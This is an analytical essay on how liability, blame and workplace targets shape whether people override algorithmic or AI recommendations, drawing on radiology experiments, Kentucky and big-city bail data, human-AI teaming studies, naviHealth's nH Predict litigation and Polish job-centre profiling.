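Doctors may say they worry about lawsuits without treating patients any differently. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) cites 2008 research by Currie and MacLeod as evidence that malpractice liability does influence doctors' decisions in general. The paper's theoretical model predicts that doctors may use AI too little when liability is moderate and too much when it is high, partly because heavy liability pushes the AI's maker to make the AI more accurate.

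The experiment that comes closest to testing this with AI is Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues' *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023). Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. The first session involved no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw results that they believed came from AI programs, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong. To vary whether a disagreement would leave a record, the researchers told the radiologists before one session that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and before another that the results would be deleted.

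The AI raised false alarms on eight healthy patients. The radiologists recommended a follow-up scan in 86.0 percent of these cases when they believed the results would stay on file, and in 80.5 percent when they believed the results would be deleted. Without AI, the figure was 51.4 percent. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems the safer legal option when its opinion is on record.

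The difference between keeping and deleting the results was statistically significant, but the evidence is weak. One radiologist saw through the cover story, leaving five who each judged eight false alarms, so a difference of 5.5 percentage points is about two readings out of 40. For the four cancers that the AI wrongly cleared, the radiologists missed 33.0 percent with the results on file and 26.7 percent with them deleted, but this difference could be due to chance. They had missed only 2.7 percent without the AI, so seeing a wrong answer affected how often they missed cancers far more than whether the results would be kept.

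These radiologists also knew that nobody could sue them. A real threat might have had a stronger effect, but the experiment can't show that it would, or that removing the threat would make doctors override more accurately.

### From a vignette to a hospital

Mock jurors read a few paragraphs and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. An expert who explained why a radiologist might reasonably doubt an alarm could change the result considerably.

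The vignettes also begin after the harm, so they leave out much of what a doctor has to consider. Suppose she believes that following the AI's advice would harm ten patients in 100 and rejecting it would harm two. Suppose also that jurors would find against her in 40 percent of harmful cases if she had followed the advice and 80 percent if she had rejected it. For every 100 patients, she could expect four findings against her if she followed the advice and 1.6 if she rejected it. Although jurors in this example find against her twice as often for harmful overrides, overriding is legally safer for her as long as it harms fewer than half as many patients as following the advice.

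These experiments leave out doctors who correctly reject bad advice, because their patients come to no harm. Participants see one disagreement that ended badly and aren't told how often the doctor had been right to disagree. An employer could check that record, and could also discipline the doctor for an override that harmed nobody. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about discipline at work and none about prosecution, which one American nurse faced after overriding a medicine cabinet.

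### Protecting a documented disagreement

A hospital's promise not to punish a doctor for a mistaken override does not bind a jury, but the hospital can influence what a jury would later learn. The double-read experiment suggests that a radiologist should record her own opinion before seeing the AI's, then look again if the two differ and record her final decision. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says this takes longer but should reduce the radiologist's liability for a missed abnormality.

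None of the AI experiments tested the effect of the written record, since the vignette told participants what the radiologist had done, whereas a court would need evidence of it. *Can shared decision-making reduce medical malpractice litigation?* describes groups of mock jurors who considered a case about prostate cancer screening in which the doctor's notes did not mention any discussion of the screening's risks and benefits. One participant remarked, "Not documented, not done," and 83 percent of those in these groups thought the doctor had fallen below the standard of care.

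A recorded first opinion can also count against the doctor. If she notes a possible bleed and then changes her mind because the AI finds nothing, the patient's lawyer can show that she was right before she deferred. That would give her a reason to examine the scan carefully before abandoning her own view, which a hospital might welcome. But it might also tempt her to write a vague first opinion.

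If accepting and rejecting advice were reviewed equally, the doctor would have to record her reasons for accepting it too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, supports a recommendation that doctors be able to give, and write down, a reason for accepting or rejecting an AI's output beyond the fact that the system produced it. It also notes that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor.

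Jurors would also need to hear about the AI's error rates, and the manufacturer's figure may not apply to the hospital where the doctor works. Half the alarms were false for the AI that caught 41 of 50 bleeds and raised 41 false alarms in 1,000 scans. In a hospital where only ten scans in 1,000 showed a bleed, it would catch about eight of them and raise about 43 false alarms, so five out of six alarms would be false. To defend a doctor who had reasonably doubted an alarm, the hospital would have to know how often its own alarms were right.

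## Field data from courts and hiring: blame, overrides and accuracy

Mock-jury studies measure whom people would blame. Records from American bail courts come closer to showing how fear of blame changes decisions at work. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. In many courts, the judge receives an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, but may disregard it.

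Judges often set money bail, a sum that the defendant must post to leave jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a 2018 case in which a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for a man who could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. As with bank loans, mistakes in bail decisions usually come to light only when the decision was lenient.

### A new recommendation in Kentucky

From March 2011, court officers in Kentucky scored defendants on a checklist of 12 questions, such as whether they had another case pending. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. An officer then described the case to a judge by telephone, sometimes mentioning the risk level, and the judge decided within minutes.

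In June 2011, a new state law began recommending release without money bail ("lenient bail") for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The scoring stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to test two theories. If a recommendation influences judges only through the information it carries, their decisions should not have changed, because they already had access to the risk levels. If it also reduces a judge's blame for a release that goes wrong, lenient bail should have become more common, but only for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The second theory resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a bad outcome is worse for people if they rejected a recommendation.

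Albright first compared changes in the use of lenient bail, using about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who received it rose by 15 percentage points more than the share of high-risk defendants who did. Only 31 percent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants had received it before, so this was an increase of about half.

High-risk defendants differ from the rest in many ways, so Albright also compared defendants near the cutoff. The recommendation applied to those with a score of 13 but not 14. After the law took effect, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cutoff than just above it. But a gap of 6.5 points had existed before the law, partly because judges treat "moderate" defendants more kindly than "high" ones. Subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 points for the effect of the recommendation. This is an increase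 of about 40 percent, since defendants with a score of 14 received lenient bail 16 percent of the time.

The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the 6.2 points might therefore come from judges who had not been using the levels before. To estimate how often judges had already used them, Albright looked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 percent, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent for marginal cases.

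Albright also examined people arrested for minor offences who had a score of zero. A judge hardly needs an algorithm to know that they are low risk, yet their rate of lenient bail rose too, from 66 percent by about 15 percentage points.

### Was it really about blame?

These results are strong evidence against the theory that recommendations only inform. They are weaker evidence about blame, which Albright did not measure. Judges may have deferred to the legislature's view that the state was jailing too many people. They may have treated the recommendation as a default, or found it easier to agree than to give even a two-word reason. Any of these would have made lenient bail more common for the same defendants. The data also cover less than three months before the law, so estimates of the earlier gaps at the borders are imprecise.

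Interviews from elsewhere make the blame explanation more believable. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large criminal courts. Several feared news coverage of a release that went wrong, and one described "not wanting to end up in the newspaper tomorrow". Another admitted citing a defendant's score to justify a release that the victim opposed. Judges could shift responsibility to the score when it supported their decision, and when it didn't, they would say they had decided "despite" it. According to Esthappan, rejecting a score hurt them politically only if they had been lenient and the defendant then got into trouble.

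Albright also cites David Hausman's study of the American immigration authorities, who released half as many detainees after their algorithm stopped recommending release. But the algorithm's predictions changed at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

Kentucky judges still often disagreed with the recommendation. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the median judge granted release without money bail to only 37 percent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The share of these defendants who got out of jail before trial, with or without paying, rose from 63 to 67 percent. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 37 points. Reducing the blame for a choice can change many decisions even when people still usually choose otherwise.

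### Judges before an election

Many American judges have to win elections, so a bad release brings them more blame at some times than at others. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges before and after competitive partisan elections. Their data cover 38,953 bail hearings before 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. Over the whole period, judges released 67 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, according to the paper's appendix.

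Just before the election, the judges who were standing became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but they went back to normal soon afterwards. If they had come to trust the algorithm more, they would have had no reason to stop after the vote. An opponent can easily use a release against the algorithm's advice in a campaign, so a judge near an election has a higher threshold for overriding a recommendation to detain. But a judge who simply wanted to look tough on dangerous defendants would have behaved the same way, with or without an algorithm.

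The extra obedience made little difference to pretrial misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny of this kind does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

The study could have missed a small improvement, though. The algorithm recommended detaining a fifth of defendants. If the judges detained ten more of every 100 people in that group, they would detain two more of every 100 defendants overall. If 30 percent of those additional detainees would otherwise have missed court or been arrested again, misconduct would fall by only 0.6 percentage points. The 17 judges heard 9,513 cases in nearly three years, too few to reliably detect such a small change in the months around an election.

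### Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), by the same three economists, provides some of the best evidence for restricting overrides. It examines 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The city's algorithm recommended detaining about 16 percent of defendants and releasing the rest. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain. Out of every 100 defendants, they jailed about ten and released about nine against the algorithm's advice.

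The economists wanted to know whether these overrides made decisions more accurate. Strict judges see less misconduct than lenient ones simply because people in jail can't miss court, so the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 whom the algorithm scored as least risky. A judge who agreed with the algorithm about who was riskier, but preferred to jail more people, would do as well as the algorithm on this test.

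This comparison is missing some data, because the judge had detained some of the 80 defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Their misconduct rate can be estimated because the city's judges worked in shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time were assigned to judges almost at random. Some judges released almost everyone with a score below a given level. The misconduct rate among the people they released must be close to the true rate for all defendants with such scores, including those whom stricter judges detained.

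Where no judge released everyone in a group, the economists plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. They repeated this for groups with different score limits until they could estimate the algorithm's results at any judge's release rate.

They found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than random selection would have, with a margin of error of roughly 28 points either way.

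The judges may have detained people who were, on average, safer than those they released. Of the 83 percent of defendants who were released, 15.9 percent missed court or were arrested again. The economists estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if the judges had released everybody. If both figures are right, only about 9 percent of the detained defendants would have missed court or been arrested again. The 9 percent figure is very uncertain, because a small error in the 14.7 percent would change it a great deal.

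The findings depend on extending those lines correctly. If the economists had ignored the random assignment and allowed for anything from all the detained defendants behaving well to all of them behaving badly, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. A more cautious version of their method, which extends each line only as far as the most lenient judge, still gives a share of at least 87 percent.

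The economists also checked whether the judges might have had other priorities. Judges still did worse than the algorithm when only new arrests or only missed court dates were counted. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally than it did, so a concern for racial fairness doesn't explain why the others did badly.

### What the better judges did

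About 10 percent of the judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others, at similar levels of risk, and they used the facts on its checklist in much the same way. A supervisor who looked only at override rates would not have found them.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or came from another state, although neither is a strong indicator of risk. They paid less attention to court officers' warnings about, for example, a threat to a witness, although such warnings do predict misconduct. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail, without reliable information about what a defendant could afford. The better judges more often released people on conditions that addressed a specific problem, such as treatment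 for drug or alcohol abuse. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and money, while the weaker judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race.

Angelova and colleagues also studied judges' decisions after they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, yet release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts. They fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and did not fall among the better ones, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

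Angelova and colleagues treat this reaction as an error of judgement. Albright points out that it could also be a response to blame, since a shocking crime brings more scrutiny of judges who release people. If so, fear of blame caused some of the wrong overrides. These judges always faced more blame for releasing people than for detaining them, so we can't tell from their record how accurate their overrides would be if the rules protected them in both cases.

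The city could try to restrict only the weaker judges. A judge's record in the first half of their cases predicted their record in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the economists could not say reliably how good each individual was. An insurer deciding which claims reviewers deserve more freedom would have the same problem, unless it could reopen enough of their cases to establish who had been right. Experience, gender, politics and legal training did not predict skill. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but a single significant result among so many comparisons could easily be a coincidence.

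Kentucky tried a more drastic restriction, a programme that automatically released without bail people arrested for low-level offences. Albright (2025) found in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* that the programme cut the total time people spent in detention by 43 percent. The rate of missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests did not change significantly. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many missed hearings one would accept to keep people out of jail.

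### Hiring managers and doctors

Employers face a similar choice when they use tests to rank job applicants and let managers depart from the ranking. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied such departures in *Discretion in Hiring*. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, managers who overrode the test recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. A high override rate was therefore a warning sign among these managers, although it didn't indicate skill either way among the bail judges. An employer can't assume that limiting overrides will prevent mostly bad ones until it has checked its own records.

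Evidence on doctors who depart from written guidelines is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which most departures had no measurable justification. But they cite other research showing that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more. Someone with expertise and a personal stake in the result may have good reasons to depart from a general rule.

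Researchers have also compared doctors using AI with AI working alone. If a doctor sees the AI's answer and has the final say, the results differ only where the doctor overrides the AI. A doctor who does worse than the AI alone must therefore have made more wrong overrides than correct ones.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields, including medicine. MIT Sloan reports that, on average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person made results worse when the AI was better.

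Peng Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 clinical studies in 2025. According to the abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors using AI rarely outperformed both doctors alone and AI alone. Doctors gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time. This complicates the advice to have staff commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Answering first can protect people from bad advice, as in the alien-prescription experiment, but it may also make them slower to accept good advice.

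In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue from such findings that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, keeping a doctor to correct its errors is likely to make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some medical workflows by 2030. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, takes the opposite view that physicians "have to be in the loop".

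Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, have a financial interest in the answer. Neal runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The essay also acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji says that doing better on a measurable task does not always help patients. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI assistant improved doctors' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. His objection is fair, and it applies equally to claims about AI alone and claims about doctors working with AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits from such teams,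 but usually on short-term measures of the task rather than on patients' health.

Some human-AI teams do outperform both of their members. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a study in which a clinician and a language model together made more accurate diagnoses than either did alone. Lam and colleagues (2025) also found that input from physicians improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases, according to *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*. A doctor can help an AI that is more accurate than she is overall if the two make different mistakes and there is a good way to decide which to believe. Giving the doctor the final say is one way to decide, but it works badly if she can't tell when the AI is wrong.

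### Rare failures and other goals

A few very harmful failures may barely change an average error rate. A reviewer who makes 50 wrong overrides that cost £100 each and one correct override that prevents a £20,000 loss is usually wrong but still saves £15,000 overall. Angelova and colleagues tested for this by weighting each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. The weighting made almost no difference, and 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

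That test covers the ordinary errors of an algorithm working as designed. It is less informative about breakdowns, such as a software fault that gives thousands of people the wrong score. Child-welfare screeners have caught some errors of that kind. A study might run for years without including such a breakdown, and its results would then not reflect staff's ability to stop one. Medical Economics also notes that language models remain unpredictable in some tests designed to trip them up, and that doctors working alone have matched or beaten AI on some cases with unusual features.

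Staff may also override because they are pursuing a goal that the system does not measure. Bail suits Angelova and colleagues' method unusually well, because the law in the city they studied required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. When sentencing, a judge may legitimately consider several goals. A hiring manager may want someone who gets on with a difficult team, and a doctor may choose a less effective treatment because the patient can't bear the side effects of the best one. Counting these decisions as errors would be a mistake, although an employee can also invent a worthy goal to excuse a bad guess. Asking for the reason at the time of the override helps to distinguish real goals from invented ones.

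Some disagreements are about policy rather than prediction. Kentucky's law recommended lenient bail for scores below 14. Albright calculates that the state would have had to set the limit at 4 to match what judges had been doing. A Kentucky judge could accept every score as accurate and still override many recommendations because she wanted to take fewer risks than the legislature did.

### How a better system changes the odds

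As a system improves, a larger share of a reviewer's overrides will be wrong, even if her skill stays the same. Suppose she overrides 60 percent of the system's errors and 5 percent of its correct decisions. The table shows what happens in 10,000 cases as the system's error rate falls.

| System's error rate | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Share of overrides that are correct | Errors without her | Errors with her |
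|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 400 | 75% | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 57% | 1,000 | 850 |
| 5% | 300 | 475 | 39% | 500 | 675 |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% | 100 | 535 |

At an error rate of 20 percent, three-quarters of her overrides are right and they reduce total errors by 800. At 1 percent, only about one override in nine is right, and total errors rise from 100 to 535. She adds more errors than she prevents once the system's error rate falls below about 7.7 percent, because a more accurate system leaves her fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overturn. Angelova and colleagues found a mild version of this effect when they compared the bail judges with a more accurate algorithm than the city's own. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90 to 95 percent.

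Her skill might decline, because a reviewer who rarely sees an error gets little practice at spotting one. Medical Economics reports that doctors performing colonoscopies have lost some proficiency after working with AI. The errors that remain may also be harder to spot.

Even at an error rate of 1 percent, where she corrects 60 errors and makes 495, her overrides do more good than harm if accepting one of the system's errors is more than 8.25 times as harmful as a wrong override. That could easily be true where accepting an error means sending home a patient with a brain bleed, and a wrong override means an unnecessary scan.

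Where wrongly overriding the system is as harmful as wrongly accepting its decision, the best override threshold is a 0.5 probability that the system is wrong, but a claims handler needs stronger evidence to reach that threshold when the system is more accurate. If the system is wrong in 20 percent of cases, a suspicious detail in the file makes an error more likely than not only if it appears more than four times as often in wrong decisions as in correct ones. If the system is wrong in 1 percent of cases, the detail has to appear more than 99 times as often. A vague feeling that a claim looks odd won't meet that standard, but a plumber's note about a burst pipe might, if the software never received it.

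Suppose she raises her standards, so that she now spots only 20 percent of the errors but wrongly objects to just one correct decision in 1,000. In 10,000 cases with an error rate of 1 percent, she would make about 20 correct overrides and 10 wrong ones. A rule protecting her overrides would have to cover the wrong ones too, because she can't tell which they are when she makes them.

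## Workplaces that discouraged overrides: insurance, job centres and child welfare

Employers set targets, review performance and decide whom to dismiss, so they can put more direct pressure on staff than an election puts on a judge. Reporters and researchers have studied an American insurance group, Poland's job centres and a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania. In all three, staff could override the computer but had reasons not to.

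### A prediction that became a target

The company naviHealth manages the care that older Americans receive after leaving hospital. Its customers are Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternatives to public Medicare. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

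Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home and gives a discharge date. Ross and Herman (2023), who investigated it for the health news site STAT, explain that it compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of six million earlier patients. But some of those patients may have left because they could no longer pay, and others because they had family to look after them. The prediction therefore reflects how long similar people stayed, which may be more or less than they needed.

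Care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, run the software, collect the medical records and talk to the patient and the nursing home. A coordinator can approve more days but cannot refuse them, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Approving days beyond the predicted date overrides the software. A coordinator who can't tell whether Medicare's rules cover further care escalates the case to a physician called a medical director, who decides. About 1,500 coordinators handle patients who are already in a facility, and the company has about 122 medical directors.

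naviHealth's target for coordinators in 2022 was to keep stays within 3 percent of the predicted days, according to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained. For 2023, naviHealth tightened this to less than 1 percent. The target applied to all of a coordinator's patients together, so if the software predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101.

Such a target, unlike a flat penalty on every override, lets a coordinator save her extra days for the patients who need them most. Frankel's contract gives hiring managers similar discretion. The target is sensible if the coordinator has enough extra days to give.

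A coordinator could approve very few extra days. One had 27 patients when the reporters visited, and the software had just predicted a 17-day stay for one of them. If it had predicted 17 days for all 27, the total would have been 459 days, and the coordinator could have approved about 14 extra days under the 2022 target and fewer than five under the 2023 one. An association of nursing homes told the Senate about a patient whom the software expected to leave after 13.2 days, but who had a prescription for 16 more days of intravenous medicine. Covering those 16 days would have taken more than three times the 2023 allowance for all 27 patients.

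Patients who left early could offset those who stayed late. The 2023 document counted "short stays", which included people who went home quickly and those who had to return to hospital. If a patient became dangerously ill in the first week and went back to hospital, the coordinator could therefore gain extra days to use for another patient.

The target would have been hard to meet even if the software's predictions were right on average. If individual stays varied around the predictions with a standard deviation of eight days, the total for 27 patients would exceed the predicted total by more than 1 percent about 46 percent of the time, by chance alone. With a 3 percent allowance, this would happen about 37 percent of the time. A coordinator could reliably meet either target only by influencing when patients left.

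A naviHealth spokesperson told the reporters that the 1 percent figure used company-wide data, in which such chance variation would mostly cancel out. But the target also appeared in a document listing one coordinator's goals, and a presentation to staff tracked the monthly results of a group of coordinators.

### What former staff described

Former employees said that coordinators who missed the target risked discipline, including dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules covered the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, was the only one of the three former coordinators in that investigation to give her name. The company put her on an improvement plan, then dismissed her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her case doesn't show that an employee could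 lose her job over the target alone.

Others described milder pressure. In 2021, before either of these targets, managers asked staff who repeatedly tried to extend stays whether they needed retraining. Lynch said her supervisor also told her that too many of her patients were filing appeals. A training document suggested that when nurses thought a patient was not safe to leave, coordinators could explain that the prediction drew on similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

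Lynch and the other two said that most of their requests for more days were denied. In 2021, staff complained that one physician kept rejecting their recommendations, including for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A coordinator in that position has little reason to make a request that will probably fail and could get her in trouble with her manager.

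Workload added to the problem. The coordinator with 27 patients had recently had 40, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly.

Several former staff found the software helpful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, and one supported its use because most people want to go home and are less likely to catch infections there. Nursing homes had long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary. If coordinators sympathised with the patients they met, or gave in to nursing homes that wanted to keep a paying resident, some limit on their discretion could have improved decisions. But a limit of 1 percent is useful only if the software is extremely accurate or the coordinators have almost no information that the software lacks. In 2023, naviHealth could not point to any peer-reviewed study of the predictions' accuracy.

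The company's own records could easily mislead it about this. If payment stops on the predicted day and the patient leaves, the prediction looks accurate, even if the patient needed another week.

### The company's account

In its February 2026 filing, UnitedHealth Group calls nH Predict a "data-driven care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan ahead. A coordinator who knows roughly when a patient will leave can order safety equipment or arrange help at home in time. Coordinators also use the prediction to decide when to review a case, although the company says the schedule depends on their clinical judgement. According to the filing, only medical directors refuse coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the software. The company has also offered documents to show that it did not pay the directors based on how many requests they approved or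 denied.

It told the STAT reporters that it judges staff on many measures and does not encourage them to use a tool to deny care.

Even if much of this is true, it doesn't settle whether the target discouraged overrides. The target could affect a case without the coordinator refusing anything, if she stopped approving days when the predicted date arrived and passed the case to a physician. According to the filing, coordinators' performance measures could not show whether medical directors relied on the software. That may be right, but the measures may still have influenced which cases the directors received.

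Outside investigators have found that denials rose. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined how Medicare Advantage insurers handled care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth in July 2019. Its denial rate for such care rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022, according to a summary in North Dakota Legislature records (2025).

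However, the subcommittee mainly examined requests for approval before care began, whereas the target concerned how long people stayed in a nursing home. The rise, which also came before the 1 percent target, is a good reason to investigate the company but weak evidence of the target's effect.

| Statement | Kind of evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators had a target of 3 percent in 2022 and 1 percent in 2023 | Internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman | How strictly managers applied it |
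| Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal | Accounts from former employees | How many people this affected, and whether they had also missed other goals |
| Denials rose sharply between 2019 and 2022 | Finding by Senate staff | Whether the software caused any of the increase |
| The software took the place of doctors in refusing care | Allegation in a lawsuit, which the company denies | No court has decided |

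### The lawsuits

The families of two dead patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors and disciplined employees who deviated from it. The complaint cites STAT's reporting for the 1 percent target, so it does not independently confirm the target.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but he let the plaintiffs continue with two claims based on their insurance contracts. In those contracts, the company promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining question is whether it kept that promise, which a court could answer without deciding whether the target made decisions worse.

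The *Order* (2026) issued on 9 March by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota requires the company to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. The company had objected that employees' disciplinary records were private and irrelevant. The magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs' request for every naviHealth employee's records, but ruled that the records of employees who recommend care were directly relevant. She postponed the question of whether nH Predict determined coverage.

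The case was still at an early stage in the autumn of 2026. In August, the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) stated that the plaintiffs had yet to ask to represent other patients in a class action. On 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the company to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their expert witnesses.

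Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar case in Kentucky. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) by JoAnne Barrows and Susan Hagood alleges that Humana worked with naviHealth to set the same 1 percent target, but it cites STAT's article about UnitedHealth as its source. In August 2025, a judge allowed claims of fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask the court to let the case proceed as a class action. The last written argument on that request is due in April 2027, so a ruling is unlikely before then.

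### Why "90 percent" is not an error rate

The Lokken complaint also alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", a figure that has spread widely online. The figure is based on the plaintiffs' claim that patients who appealed against a denial won more than 90 percent of the time. They make this claim "upon information and belief", meaning they think it is true but have not yet proved it. They add that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a study of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, which are a different kind of insurance.

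*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) gives more relevant figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against about 12 percent of denied requests for approval, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded.

Out of 1,000 denials, that would mean 120 appeals and about 96 reversals. Nobody has checked the other 880, so the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from just under 10 percent, if all of those were correct, to nearly 98 percent, if none were. The appeals don't reveal the true share, because people who appeal differ from those who don't. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but the sickest patients, who may have the strongest cases, may be too ill to do so.

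A reversal also does not always mean that the denial was a mistake, because the patient may since have got worse or supplied better evidence. One patient can win several appeals, as did a woman in California who kept receiving new denials after earlier ones were overturned. Losing an appeal does not prove that the insurer was right, either. Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, lost two appeals against UnitedHealthcare before a judge ruled that it should have paid for her whole stay.

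Even if somebody reviewed every denial, they would learn only how often the denials were wrong. To find the software's error rate, they would also have to check its predictions for patients whose payments continued, some of whom may have stayed longer than they needed to.

A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate further. An insurer that loses most appeals against its denials should reopen a random sample of the denials that nobody challenged.

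### Polish job centres

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using a computer to sort unemployed people into three categories, called profiles. An employee interviewed the person and entered the answers, and the computer chose the profile. The profile determined what help the person could receive, and the third offered the fewest options.

Employees could change the result, but they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a study of the scheme by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The reported reasons for leaving it unchanged include lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective.

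Such a low rate would be reasonable if the computer were almost always right. But if it put 5 percent of people in the wrong category, staff could have corrected only about an eighth of its mistakes, even if every change they made was an improvement. It is also hard to say what counted as a "wrong" category, because the profiles were used to ration help as well as to describe people's needs.

Of the three reasons, a promise not to punish overrides would address only the fear of supervisors. The rate of 0.58 percent doesn't show how many employees held back out of that fear. It may also understate how often they disagreed, because an employee who wanted a different profile could try to get it without an override by recording the answers differently.

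Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the scheme lacked a proper basis in statute, and the government abolished it in 2019.

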